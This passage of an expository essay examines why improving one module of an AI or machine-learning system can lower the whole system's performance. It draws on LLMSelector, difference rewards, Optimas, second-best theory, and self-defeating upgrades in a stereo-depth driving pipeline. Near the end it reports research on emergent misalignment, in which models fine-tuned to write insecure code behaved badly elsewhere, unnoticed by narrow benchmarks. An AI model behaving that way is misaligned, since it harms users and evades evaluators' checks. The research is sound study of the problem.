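- Replacing a model with one that performs better in its own module never lowers another module's performance.

The long search results in the last example violate the assumption that improving one module doesn't hurt another. If all three assumptions hold, the best model for each module is part of the best system. A developer can then find that model without knowing which models the other modules will use.

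LLMSelector goes through the modules one at a time and, for each training task separately, assigns the current module the model that performs best in it on that task. After one pass through the *L* modules, each task has its own best combination of models, and LLMSelector returns the most common one. Chen and colleagues prove that this combination has the highest accuracy on the training tasks if each task has a unique best combination.

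That proviso is very strong. The analysis scores each task as 0 or 1, so a unique best combination means that exactly one combination solves the task. A combination's accuracy is then the share of tasks that only it can solve, so the combination that is most often the unique best has the highest accuracy. Chen and colleagues' own results are far from meeting this condition. On LiveCodeBench, where the task was to predict a program's output, a system that used GPT-4o for every module scored 86%, and one that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout scored 89%. The two systems must therefore have had at least 75% of the questions in common among those they solved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions about modules do not always hold in practice, but argue that the method is still useful because it works well in experiments.

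To score a module, LLMSelector gives a language model the question, every module's output, the final answer and the correct answer. This "diagnoser" assesses whether the module caused a mistake. LLMSelector can also add the system's result to the score, with an adjustable weight. This score is local, but unlike an ordinary benchmark, it measures the module on inputs that the rest of the system produced.

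Chen and colleagues demonstrate the method on 100 artificial questions, each with a large table of small arithmetic problems. One module locates the problem with a given ID, and another solves it. A typical problem is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11), which equals 49 because a true comparison counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always located the right problem but treated 10.9 as less than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the problems without error but often located the wrong one. When one model filled both modules, the best score was 30%, with Gemini. LLMSelector assigned Claude to locating and Gemini to solving, and the system scored 100%.

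Greedy search, which judged each replacement by the accuracy of the whole system, got stuck with GPT-4o mini in both modules because no single replacement raised that accuracy. Birnbaum importance may explain why. In a series of two modules, the locating module's importance equals the solving module's success rate, so even a perfect locator adds almost nothing if the solver almost never succeeds. GPT-4o mini scored 0% when it filled both roles. The diagnoser, which judged the locator's output directly, identified Claude as an improvement. The gain was real but did not show in the end-to-end score, so a ratchet on that score would have discarded it.

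The questions suited this method because each model failed at what the other did well. On four established benchmarks, LLMSelector scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best single model.

One of Chen and colleagues' own examples suggests that the best model for one module can depend on which models are used in the others. In a system where one module drafts an answer, another criticises it and a third revises it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best single model to use for all three. But as a critic it tended to approve its own drafts. LLMSelector assigned Claude to draft and revise, and GPT-4o to criticise, which corrected an answer that the all-Claude system got wrong. If GPT-4o is a better critic than Claude of Claude's drafts but not of its own, the best critic depends on which model wrote the draft, so a benchmark cannot identify a single best one.

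### Scores that agree with the system's score

The LLMSelector paper takes the local scores as given and examines when they lead to the best system. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had earlier worked on the reverse problem of designing local scores that lead to the best system. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, consider a "collective" of agents, each of which tries to maximise its own payoff, while a world utility *G* rates the whole system. Their everyday example is laws against insider trading, which make a trade unattractive to the trader when it would harm the economy.

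A system is factored if every agent's payoff agrees with *G* about that agent's choices. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define this by comparing an agent's actual move with the other moves it could have made while everyone else's stayed the same. The move must have the same rank by the agent's payoff as by *G*, in every situation. In terms of modules, let *a* and *b* be two versions of module *i*, and let *r* stand for the rest of the system. The local score *g*ᵢ is factored if, for every *a*, *b* and *r*,

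*g*ᵢ(*a*, *r*) > *g*ᵢ(*b*, *r*) exactly when *G*(*a*, *r*) > *G*(*b*, *r*).

A separate benchmark has difficulty meeting this condition. Its score depends on the version of the module but not on *r*, so it always ranks *a* and *b* in the same order. It can be factored only if the whole system performs better with the higher-ranked version, whatever the other modules are.

The simplest factored score is *G* itself. Each agent's payoff then agrees perfectly with the system's but also varies with everything the other agents do, so in a large system an agent can hardly tell whether its own move helped. Tumer and Agogino use the term "learnability" for how easily an agent can tell this.

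A difference reward improves learnability and remains factored. It subtracts from *G* the value that *G* would have if the module were replaced by a fixed default, *c*:

*D*ᵢ(*a*, *r*) = *G*(*a*, *r*) − *G*(*c*, *r*).

If a developer now replaces version *b* with version *a*, the reward changes by

*D*ᵢ(*a*, *r*) − *D*ᵢ(*b*, *r*) = [*G*(*a*, *r*) − *G*(*c*, *r*)] − [*G*(*b*, *r*) − *G*(*c*, *r*)] = *G*(*a*, *r*) − *G*(*b*, *r*).

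The term with the default doesn't depend on the module's version, so any rise in the reward is an equal rise in *G*. For example, suppose the Norway system answers 70 of 100 requests correctly, but only 40 if the search specialist returns nothing. The specialist's difference reward is then 30. If a new version brings the total to 76, the reward rises to 36.

This argument works for any default. Tumer and Agogino explain that the choice affects only learnability. One common choice removes the agent altogether, so that the reward measures what the system would lose without it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never been born. Subtracting the average of *G* over the agent's possible moves usually gives better learnability but is harder to compute.

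Tumer and Wolpert compared these rewards on a problem in which each of 100 agents decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set. The aim was to bring the average error of the chosen devices as close to zero as possible. After 200 steps, agents that learned from *G* alone had made poor progress. Agents that learned from the difference between *G* and its average over their own moves did best, and a greedy search on *G* came in between. With 1,000 devices, the greedy search's result was up to twenty times worse than the difference reward's.

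Unlike a separate benchmark, the difference reward requires a developer to run the whole system with the module's current version and again with the default, and to repeat the measurement when another module changes. Teams that use it can still propose changes independently, but they need one another's modules to test them.

### Learning a local score from the system's results

An approach that takes less computation is to train a model to predict which local outputs lead to good final results. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a separate reward function for each module. It can then improve the modules, for example by rewriting a prompt, retraining a small language model or changing the number of documents that a search tool returns.

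To train a module's reward function, Optimas runs the system up to that module and samples two possible outputs. It continues from each output through the rest of the system, several times if the later modules behave randomly, and labels the output with the higher average final score *y*⁺ and the other *y*⁻. Training minimises the average over many such pairs of

−log *σ*(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)), where *σ*(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*)).

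This quantity is small when the reward *r* is much higher for the better output. Wu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the function that minimises it ranks a module's outputs by the average final score each leads to.

The ranking can become outdated whenever another module changes. If the writing specialist improves, documents it used to handle badly may become useful, and the search specialist's reward function will then score them too low. The writing specialist's reward function may become unreliable if a new search specialist supplies texts unlike any in its training data. Optimas therefore collects a few new pairs and updates the reward functions after each change. It also keeps a change only if the whole system's score rises on a small validation set, usually 20 examples.

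Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems with three to five modules each:

| Task | Measure | Before | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending products | Accuracy | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Answering medical questions | Accuracy | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Searching biomedical records | Rank of first correct result | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Answering multi-step questions | Word overlap (F1) | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
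| Writing code | Pass rate | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best alternative, but for product recommendation and code they did not compare Optimas with the highest-scoring alternative. If we use the highest score for every task, including the unimproved system's, the average gain is about 10.6%. Some of the gains are uncertain because the test sets were small. The product test had 99 users, so a gain of three points is only three more correct recommendations.

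Changes to modules can easily fail to help. Wu and colleagues tried three other methods on all five systems, and in nine of the 15 cases the system's average score fell, though sometimes by less than a point. One of the three, TextGrad, uses written criticism from a language model to improve prompts. Lee and colleagues note in their survey that the success of such methods is supported mainly by experiments rather than theory.

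Wu and colleagues also measured how often a local score was higher for the output that led to the better final result. GPT-4o, asked to judge the outputs after seeing 20 examples, was right 49.5% of the time on average, no better than the 50% expected from random guessing. How plausible one module's output looks may therefore have very little to do with how good the system's final answer is. LLMSelector's diagnoser had an easier job than this GPT-4o judge because it could see the correct answer and what every module had done. Optimas's reward functions were right 78% of the time, ranging from 65% on the medical system to 91% on the code system.

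Even Optimas's scores were only roughly aligned. When Wu and colleagues varied the number of documents retrieved in the system for multi-step questions, the local reward was highest with 5 documents and the system's score was highest with 10. Following the local reward would have lowered the system's score only slightly, from 0.365 to 0.360. In the same system, a reward function had learned to give short answers higher scores. This suits a measure based on word overlap, but alignment with *G* helps users only as far as *G* measures what they need.

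If each module has a unique best setting given the others, Optimas provably converges to a point where no change to a single module would improve the system, but changing two modules together still might. Tumer and Wolpert's factored systems have the same limitation.

### When the best version depends on the other modules

Suppose the Norway system scores 70 with a search specialist that returns short extracts and a writing specialist that works well with them. Replacing only the search specialist with one that returns full documents lowers the score to 62. Replacing only the writing specialist with one designed for full documents lowers the score to 66, because the extracts contain too little for it to work with. Replacing both raises the score to 85. A developer who tests one replacement at a time will reject both, even with a perfectly factored score, because either change alone makes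 the system worse.

This differs from the table task, where Claude was the better locator whichever model solved the problems. A local score could show that improvement even though the system's accuracy did not. Here, the better search specialist depends on the writing specialist, so no score for the search specialist alone can rank the options correctly in both cases.

Stuart Kauffman's NK model, developed to study biological evolution, shows how quickly such dependence increases the number of places where a ratchet can get stuck. A system has *N* parts, each of which comes in two versions. A part's contribution depends on its own version and those of *K* other parts, and each combination of versions gives a random contribution between 0 and 1. The system's score is the average contribution of its parts. A local peak is a configuration that no change to a single part can improve.

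If *K* = 0, each part has one version that is better whatever versions the other parts have. There is therefore only one peak, and a ratchet that tries each part in turn will reach it. Simon's thief is in this situation, because he can set each dial of the safe separately by listening for its click.

If *K* = *N* − 1, every part depends on all the others, and changing one part gives every part a new random contribution. The score of each configuration is then independent of its neighbours' scores. A configuration has *N* neighbours that differ from it in one part, and it is a peak if it has the highest score in that group of *N* + 1. By symmetry the probability of this is 1/(*N* + 1). Since there are 2^*N* configurations, the expected number of peaks is

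2^*N* / (*N* + 1).

With ten parts this is 1,024/11, or about 93 peaks. An average configuration scores 0.5, an average peak about 0.65, and the best of all 1,024 about 0.79. A developer who keeps only improvements will do better than chance but will probably stop well short of the best system. Once she reaches a configuration that is better than 90% of the others, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of its ten neighbours is better.

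Most real systems probably lie between these extremes, and where the dependencies fall matters as much as how many there are. Suppose the ten parts form two modules of five, and each part depends on the four others in its module but on nothing outside it. Each module has 32 versions and about 5.3 peaks, so a developer who changes one part at a time still faces about 28 peaks in the whole system. If she replaces whole modules instead, she can benchmark all 32 versions of each module separately, 64 in total, and combine the two winners. If the tests are accurate, the combination is certain to be the best of the 1,024 configurations, because neither module's performance depends on the other.

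Improving modules separately works badly if closely related decisions end up in different modules. Suppose the search module reports areas in square kilometres while the calculation module expects square miles. Each team tests switching its own module to the other unit while the other team's module stays the same, and finds that this fixes the problem. Both teams install the change on the same day, and the units still don't match. If both teams keep switching at the same time, the system never improves, even though each team's test was correct and agreed with the system's own score.

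Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated this cycling in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (2004). The two teams could stop cycling by taking turns, with each testing its change against the other's latest version, or by agreeing on a unit as a design rule. Either way, they would have to coordinate a decision that each had been making alone.

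## How a better part can make the whole worse

The two teams with mismatched units went wrong because they changed their modules on the same day. A system can also get worse when only one team changes its module, even if the change corrects an error.

Suppose one module estimates Norway's urban population, another estimates its rural population, and the system adds the two. Both modules use the same old map of city limits, which leaves out some new suburbs. The urban estimate is 200,000 too low and the rural estimate is 200,000 too high, so the total is right. A developer then gives the urban module a new map. Its estimate is now correct, but the total is 200,000 too high because the system counts the suburbs twice.

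In units of 100,000 people, the modules had biases of −2 and +2, and correcting one of them moved the error in the total from 0 to 2. If the biases are *b*₁ and *b*₂, the squared error of the total is

(*b*₁ + *b*₂)² = *b*₁² + *b*₂² + 2*b*₁*b*₂.

Each module's benchmark measures only that module's bias, so neither benchmark includes the last term. When the biases have opposite signs, this term is negative and makes the total more accurate. Removing either bias makes the term zero, and that gain in accuracy is lost.

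Correcting one error does harm only if the two errors cancel fairly strongly. Suppose they vary from case to case around zero, with standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ and correlation *ρ*. Removing the first error entirely makes the total less accurate only if *ρ* < −*σ*₁ / (2*σ*₂). For errors of equal size, the correlation must be below −0.5. If the errors are independent, removing either one always helps. The danger therefore comes from errors with a common cause, like the old map, or from modules adjusted to offset each other's errors.

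### The second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described a general version of this problem in 1956 in their theory of the second best. They showed that when some of the conditions for maximising a function cannot be met, meeting more of the others does not reliably increase its value. Lipsey (2017) explains in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* that establishing the ideal condition in one market may raise or lower welfare if another market still lacks it.

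Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, illustrates this with a small country that produces good X and imports goods Y and Z. If nothing else distorts the economy, the best policy is no tariffs. But if the tariff on Z has to stay, the best tariff on Y may be higher than the one on Z, lower but still above zero, or negative, meaning a subsidy. The subsidy is best if people use Y together with Z, as they use printers with ink, because cheaper printers lead them to buy more of the ink that the tariff discourages. In the population example, as long as the rural bias stays at +2, the best urban bias is −2, not 0.

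Lipsey accepts one important exception, when two parts of an economy do not affect each other and so neither has to compensate for the other's faults. But he knows of few cases, if any, where anyone has shown empirically that two parts are separate in this way.

Lipsey also disagrees with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng about what to do when nobody knows how the parts interact. Ng recommends following the ideal rule anyway. Lipsey replies that this is justified only if the ideal conditions held everywhere to begin with, and that otherwise it is better to change nothing. Near a smooth peak, a small step in the wrong direction loses more than an equal step in the right direction gains, so a step taken blindly loses on average.

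AI developers can usually find out whether a change helps, because they can run the whole system with and without it. Lipsey accepts piecemeal improvement but wants economists to judge each change in its own context. For an AI developer, that means testing a new module in the system that will use it.

### Changing anything changes everything

Machine learning engineers have long known that modules depend on one another in this way. Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) stated the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. If a model learns from several input signals and the distribution of one changes, the best way to use the others may change too. They apply the principle to learning settings, training data selection and nearly every other adjustment.

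Engineers sometimes build compensating errors into a system on purpose. Suppose a model predicts delivery times in cities, and another team needs predictions for the countryside. The quickest solution is a small second model that takes the first one's prediction and adds, say, ten minutes. If someone later improves the first model to account for country roads, the second still adds ten minutes, and the final prediction gets worse. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such models a correction cascade. They warn that it can cause an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate harms the system. They suggest training the original model to make the corrections itself, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model for the new problem.

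A team that corrects a badly calibrated signal can accidentally make another team's model suddenly worse, because the model learned from the signal and adapted to its errors. The first team may not know that the model exists, since other teams can read a module's output from a shared file or log without telling anyone. One defence is to keep a frozen copy of the old signal until engineers have tested the new one. However, frozen copies go out of date, and someone has to maintain several versions.

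The principle establishes less than its name suggests, because a change that affects everything may affect most things only slightly, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, and some of the effects may be improvements. The Google paper gives no figures for how often an improvement does harm. *Piccolo* (2026), which describes a method for improving a decision model together with its training data, measures one example. Changing the input's layout, without altering the model's weights, raised the score on one text benchmark by 1.14 points and lowered the score on another benchmark, DataJevBench, by 3.00. If one downstream module relied on the ability tested by the first benchmark and another relied on the ability tested by DataJevBench, the new layout might help the first module and harm the second.

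### A corrected detector and a worse caption

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested what happens when people correct one part of a working pipeline. The pipeline captioned photographs in three steps. A visual detector listed words for what it recognised, with a confidence score for each. A language model turned these words into 500 candidate sentences without seeing the photograph. A reranker then compared the sentences with the photograph and chose one.

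One photograph showed a keyboard and a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector also listed a computer that was not there, and the caption placed the bear on top of a computer. The researchers removed "computer" and gave the remaining words full confidence. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, because the language model had rated a bear in glasses as unlikely. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) suggests that raising the confidence for "glasses" from 0.63 to 1 helped a sentence containing that word rank first.

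Nushi and colleagues used 1,000 photographs to measure the usual effect of corrections. Paid online workers corrected one component's output, the rest of the system ran on the corrected version, and workers rated the resulting captions.

| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
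| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Most corrections helped, so the teddy bear case is not typical. Correcting the three components one at a time produced gains that sum to 27.5 percentage points, and correcting all three together gained 29.1, so large improvements to different components added up in this system.

The exception was the list of activities. When people corrected it, the captions did not measurably improve. The share of satisfactory captions fell by 0.7 points, or seven photographs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. One reason is that the detector already recognised activities more precisely than objects. Another is that the language model could not always make sensible sentences from the right verbs, and wrote of a woman "holding an office". A rule that keeps any change that raises the detector's own benchmark score would still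 have kept the corrected activities.

Kästner and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of a specification, which would define the correct output for each input. They compare the caption system with tax software, where one component calculates income, another calculates deductions and a third writes the tax return. Correcting the income component may reveal an error in the deductions that the first error had hidden. Errors can therefore offset each other in ordinary software too, but developers can tell from the specification what to correct next. The caption system has no specification for whether its language model should accept a bear in glasses.

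Components can conflict even when each meets its specification. Kästner and colleagues' standard example is a telephone system with call forwarding and call waiting. Each feature works alone, but they conflict when a second call reaches a busy line because each would handle it differently.

### When retraining does not help

In these examples, the rest of the system stayed the same after the correction, and retraining it might have solved the problem. For instance, if the rural estimate were always 200,000 too high, the system could learn to subtract 200,000 from the total. A more serious kind of failure remains even after the other modules have adapted.

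Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement. A developer replaces an upstream model *v* with a version *v*′ that performs better on its own test. She then retrains every downstream model, meaning every model that uses *v*'s output directly or indirectly, with the same learning algorithm as before. If at least one downstream model *w* still becomes worse, the improvement is self-defeating. In terms of test losses, where lower is better,

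ℓ(*v*′) < ℓ(*v*) but ℓ(*w*′) > ℓ(*w*),

where *w*′ is the retrained version of *w*.

To explain how this can happen, Wu, Guo and colleagues divide the downstream model's error into three parts. Their division is easiest to follow with four levels of loss on the downstream task:

- *L*₀ is the lowest loss that any system could achieve.
- *L*₁ is the lowest loss that any downstream model could achieve using the upstream model's output.
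- *L*₂ is the lowest loss that a downstream model of the chosen type could achieve using that output.
- *L*₃ is the loss of the downstream model that the developer actually trained.

The excess loss is then

*L*₃ − *L*₀ = (*L*₁ − *L*₀) + (*L*₂ − *L*₁) + (*L*₃ − *L*₂).

The three terms are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. An upstream improvement is self-defeating if it increases their sum.

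**Upstream error** rises when the new output contains less of the information the downstream task needs. Suppose an image model learns to distinguish cats from dogs, and a downstream model uses its internal representation to identify dog breeds. A new version might separate cats from dogs more accurately by representing all dogs in almost the same way. The representation then lacks the differences needed to tell breeds apart, and retraining the breed classifier can't restore them.

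**Downstream approximation error** rises when the downstream model is too simple to use the better output. In Wu, Guo and colleagues' illustration, the upstream model assigns each example to a point on a plane, and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. The old upstream model puts the points in the wrong places, but a line can separate them fairly easily. The new one puts them closer to their true positions, where only a curve separates the classes well, so the best straight line makes more mistakes than before.

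**Downstream estimation error** rises when the downstream model could use the better output but has too little training data to learn how. In a second illustration, the downstream model can draw curves and learns from six labelled examples. The new points require a more complicated curve than the old ones, and although a suitable curve exists, six examples are not enough to find it.

With two upstream models, part of the upstream error depends on how well they fit together. Wu, Guo and colleagues call this part **upstream compatibility error**. It can arise in the population example if the size of the map error varies from country to country. When both modules use the old map, their errors cancel in every country. Once the urban module has the new map, the total contains the rural module's error. The system cannot learn to subtract this error because neither estimate indicates its size. Even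 a perfect upstream model can therefore make the system worse. This can happen only if the upstream model and the system have different targets, such as the urban population and the total, since otherwise the system could copy the perfect model's answer.

Compatibility error can also rise because two models become too similar. Suppose two checkers review ten figures, five of them correct, and both approve all five correct ones. The first also approves two wrong figures, and the second approves a different wrong one. If the writing specialist uses only figures that both checkers approve, it makes no mistakes. The developer then improves the first checker so that it gives the same answers as the second. The first checker now makes one mistake instead of two, but both checkers approve the same wrong figure, so the writing specialist uses it. Retraining the specialist can't help, because nothing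 in the checkers' answers distinguishes that figure from the correct ones. Systems that combine models by voting face the same risk.

### Better depth estimates and worse detection

Wu, Guo and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. The system takes a pair of images from two side-by-side cameras. A depth model estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the two images. The system converts these disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which separate models detect cars and pedestrians.

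Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. If *d* is the disparity and *C* is a constant of the cameras, the depth is *z* = *C* / *d*, so a small disparity error *δ* causes a depth error of about

*z*² × *δ* / *C*.

The same disparity error therefore produces a depth error 16 times as large at 40 metres as at 10 metres. The old depth model learned by minimising depth errors, which made it concentrate on distant points, while the new one minimised disparity errors, which gave more weight to nearby points.

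The benchmark for both was the average disparity error on KITTI, a public collection of street scenes:

| Distance | Old depth model | New depth model |
|---|---|---|
| All points | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Up to 20 metres | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| 20 to 40 metres | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Over 40 metres | 1.12 | 1.20 |

The new model is better overall but worse beyond 20 metres. If the overall figure is an average over points, roughly four fifths of the points must be within 20 metres, so the benchmark mostly measures short-range accuracy. (One caption in the paper reverses the ranges in which each model is better, but the figures used here agree with the main text.)

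Wu, Guo and colleagues then retrained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each depth model's output. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one enough, either in three dimensions or as seen from above.

| Detector and target | 3D, old depth | 3D, new depth | From above, old depth | From above, new depth |
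|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.91 | 38.75 | 50.34 | 49.30 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.64 | 32.78 | 43.79 | 42.77 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 | 38.51 | 31.47 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.02 | 43.10 | 50.49 | 48.29 |

Seven of the eight scores fell, and the other, Frustum PointNet's 3D score for pedestrians, barely moved. Point-RCNN's pedestrian scores fell the most, by about 7 points. All the car scores fell by about 1 point. The paper reports one result for each combination and no variation between training runs, so losses that small could partly be chance, although they occurred with both detectors.

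The car detectors probably did worse because of an upstream error, as the new depth model was less accurate at the fairly long distances where most cars were. It is debatable whether the new model was any better for this purpose. The old one had learned to minimise errors in depth, and might well have scored higher on a benchmark that measured them. The car result is therefore evidence against the premise that the depth model had really improved, since the benchmark actually used rewarded accuracy at the wrong distances.

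The pedestrian result is stronger evidence against monotonicity. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model was more accurate, so the detectors had better information about every person tested. But the detectors were trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones now had noisier shapes. Wu, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like.

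To test this explanation, they removed pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training data. The new depth model then outperformed the old one with both detectors, raising Point-RCNN's 3D score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14. The harm had come from how the detectors learned, not from a lack of information.

Only Frustum PointNet improved on its original score, rising from 43.02 to 46.14. Removing the distant pedestrians had lowered Point-RCNN's score with the old depth model from 34.42 to 30.53, and the new depth model raised it only to 34.20.

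When Wu, Guo and colleagues supplied the true disparities, the scores in the table rose 15 to 28 points above those with the old depth model. So a perfect depth model would still have improved all the detectors, even though a slightly better one made most of them worse.

### How common is this?

The driving study shows that self-defeating improvements can occur with real models and data, but not how often. It compared only one pair of depth models, which had been trained to minimise different errors. That makes a mismatch more likely than if the new model had simply learned from more data. Wu, Guo and colleagues say that improving an upstream model often helps downstream models in practice, though they cite an exception in which some training techniques made image models more accurate on their original task but less useful for others.

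In *Maintaining Performance of a Machine Learning System Against Imperfect Retraining*, Wang and Machida (2024) mathematically modeled a system with one upstream and one downstream model. They assumed that successfully retraining a deteriorated upstream model had a 25% chance of making an acceptable downstream model unacceptable. They then compared two policies. Under one, developers retrain whichever model falls below its required standard. Under the other, they wait until the downstream model, and so the system, falls below standard.

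Under Wang and Machida's equations and assumed values, the system is acceptable 74.5% of the time with prompt repair and 72.5% with waiting. Prompt repair would lose its advantage only if about two thirds of upstream repairs did such harm. So even if a moderate share of repairs make the whole system worse, it may still be better to repair a deteriorating module than to leave it alone, though this depends on the other assumed values, such as how quickly each model deteriorates.

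More recent work has found related failures in systems built from language models. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes a workflow for designing chips that use light. The researchers gave each stage to the language model that had scored highest at that stage. This improved only the first stage, which extracts the relevant items from the request, and the workflow as a whole succeeded no more often. The stage that selects components did worse than in any workflow that used a single model throughout.

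The paper's explanation is that models respond differently to the format and wording of their input, so one model's output may not suit the next. This is plausible, but the experiment changed several stages at once and did not isolate the cause. LLMSelector did gain from mixing models, but its scores came from runs of the whole system, which would have exposed a model that could not work with the previous model's output.

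*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) studies language-model pipelines that solve mathematics problems in stages. When later stages do not see the original problem, the pipeline can lose details, reducing accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points. One repair is to show a stage the original problem again. On the MATH-500 benchmark, showing it to the stage before the point where information was lost made the pipeline worse than no repair for all seven models tested. On both benchmarks in that experiment, showing it to the stage after that point worked better for all seven. Giving one stage more information may therefore harm the pipeline if the next stage cannot receive that information.

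This happened across seven models, but the experiment tested one kind of repair in a pipeline with a known leak. Neither this experiment nor the chip study retrained the later stages, so neither meets the definition of a self-defeating improvement. Both are closer to the everyday case where a developer replaces one component and leaves the others unchanged.

Some developers have improved their systems one part at a time without relying on the parts' separate scores. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), a report on systems in commercial use, recommends replacing one model in a pipeline, such as the retrieval model, and testing the result while the main language model stays fixed. According to the report, this greatly accelerated optimisation. It also warns that a model can meet its own response-time target while the pipeline misses the target for the whole task,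 and recommends measuring both.

To estimate how common self-defeating improvements are, researchers would need a representative sample of the upgrades developers make. For each upgrade, they would have to retrain the downstream models, test the whole system and repeat the training enough times to distinguish small losses from random variation. Examples chosen because something went wrong can't show how often upgrades backfire, no matter how many are collected.

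### Possible repairs

The right fix depends on which error has grown. A more flexible downstream model can reduce approximation error, and more or better-chosen training data can reduce estimation error, as the pedestrian experiment shows. Neither will recover information that the upstream model has discarded. To get it back, developers have to change the upstream model, restore the old one or give the downstream model another source.

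Joint training adjusts the upstream model according to the downstream model's errors. It could have taught the depth model to be accurate at the distances where cars appear. But downstream tasks can conflict. The car detectors needed accurate depth far away, while the pedestrian test rewarded accuracy nearby, so developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each task. That decision becomes much harder when, as Wu, Guo and colleagues point out, an upstream model has hundreds or thousands of dependents.

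They also list other obstacles: a cloud provider may own one of the models, the training data may be in separate data centres, or one model may need an update every few hours while another is too expensive to retrain that often. Some modules pass back no gradient, as is usual in the systems Lee and colleagues survey. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues' Optimas offers a partial substitute by training each module's local score to predict the final result.

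Developers can also limit how much an upstream change alters the input to other modules. Wu, Guo and colleagues suggest calibrating a classifier's outputs, so that about 80% of the cases it gives an 80% probability are positive. If every version is calibrated this way, a downstream rule such as "ask a person to check anything below 80%" keeps roughly the same meaning after an upgrade. They also suggest training downstream models to tolerate changes in their inputs.

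Changing the instruction for what one stage passes to the next can have a large effect, good or bad. In *The Decomposition Tax*, asking a stage that writes lists to preserve the relationships between the items reduced the loss on MATH-500 for all nine models tested. With gemma-3-12B, rewriting one stage's instruction raised the loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points.

A fixed format would not have prevented the losses in the driving system, because both depth models already output a disparity for every point in the image. They differed only in where they were accurate. To detect that difference before an upgrade, developers would have had to score the depth model separately for each range of distances and reject a new version that was less accurate at the distances where the detectors needed accuracy.

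## Specialists trained apart and joined in one model

In the driving system, a new depth model changed the detectors' input but not their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Those stayed the same until someone retrained the detectors. Modules inside a single network may not have this protection. If they share weights, training one can alter another, and we can no longer assume that each can be improved separately.

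Developers of language models still have good reasons to put specialists into one network. Running several specialised models is often too expensive, as Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-MOPD*. A specialist may also perform poorly outside its subject. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that each of the twelve specialists used to build its language model does best in its own field but is "neither balanced nor deployable alone". Many developers therefore train specialists separately and join them at the end.

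### Why training one skill changes another

Suppose a network has a loss on task A and a loss on task B, with gradients *g*_A and *g*_B. A small training step on task A moves the weights by −*η**g*_A, where *η* is the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on task B then changes by

−*η*(*g*_A · *g*_B).

Training a network on task A also improves it at task B if the gradients for the two tasks point in similar directions. If they point in opposing directions, the network gets worse at B, and the training data for A contain nothing to correct this. A severe loss of an old ability during training on a new one is called catastrophic forgetting.

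*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, first on following instructions, then on mathematics and finally on software engineering. For comparison, they also trained a separate specialist in each subject. The model trained in sequence achieved 98% of the specialist's gain in following instructions but only 57% of the gain in mathematics. Its mathematics score fell while it was learning software engineering. The first skill survived better than the second, so the order of training alone does not determine what a model forgets.

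Training on everything at once can cause other problems. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that joint reinforcement learning repeatedly made a corporate language model worse at following instructions. The model pursued the other rewards and became less strict about the user's constraints. Long training on a single subject, however, lowered its scores on general benchmarks. By contrast, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that training Xiaomi's model on coding tasks also improved its results in mathematics and general reasoning.

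Narrow training can even change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the effect is broad but varies from one test question to another. They compared the models' internal activity before and after narrow training. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with those on test prompts, as one would expect if both rely on the same weights.

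Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules for one narrow task. No strong run learned the task equally well while staying better aligned in general, and a benchmark that scored only the narrow task would not detect the broader misalignment. However, the original model's internal activity on a test question helped predict how badly the trained model would answer it, so developers might be able to identify some of the riskier questions in advance.

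### What the specialists share

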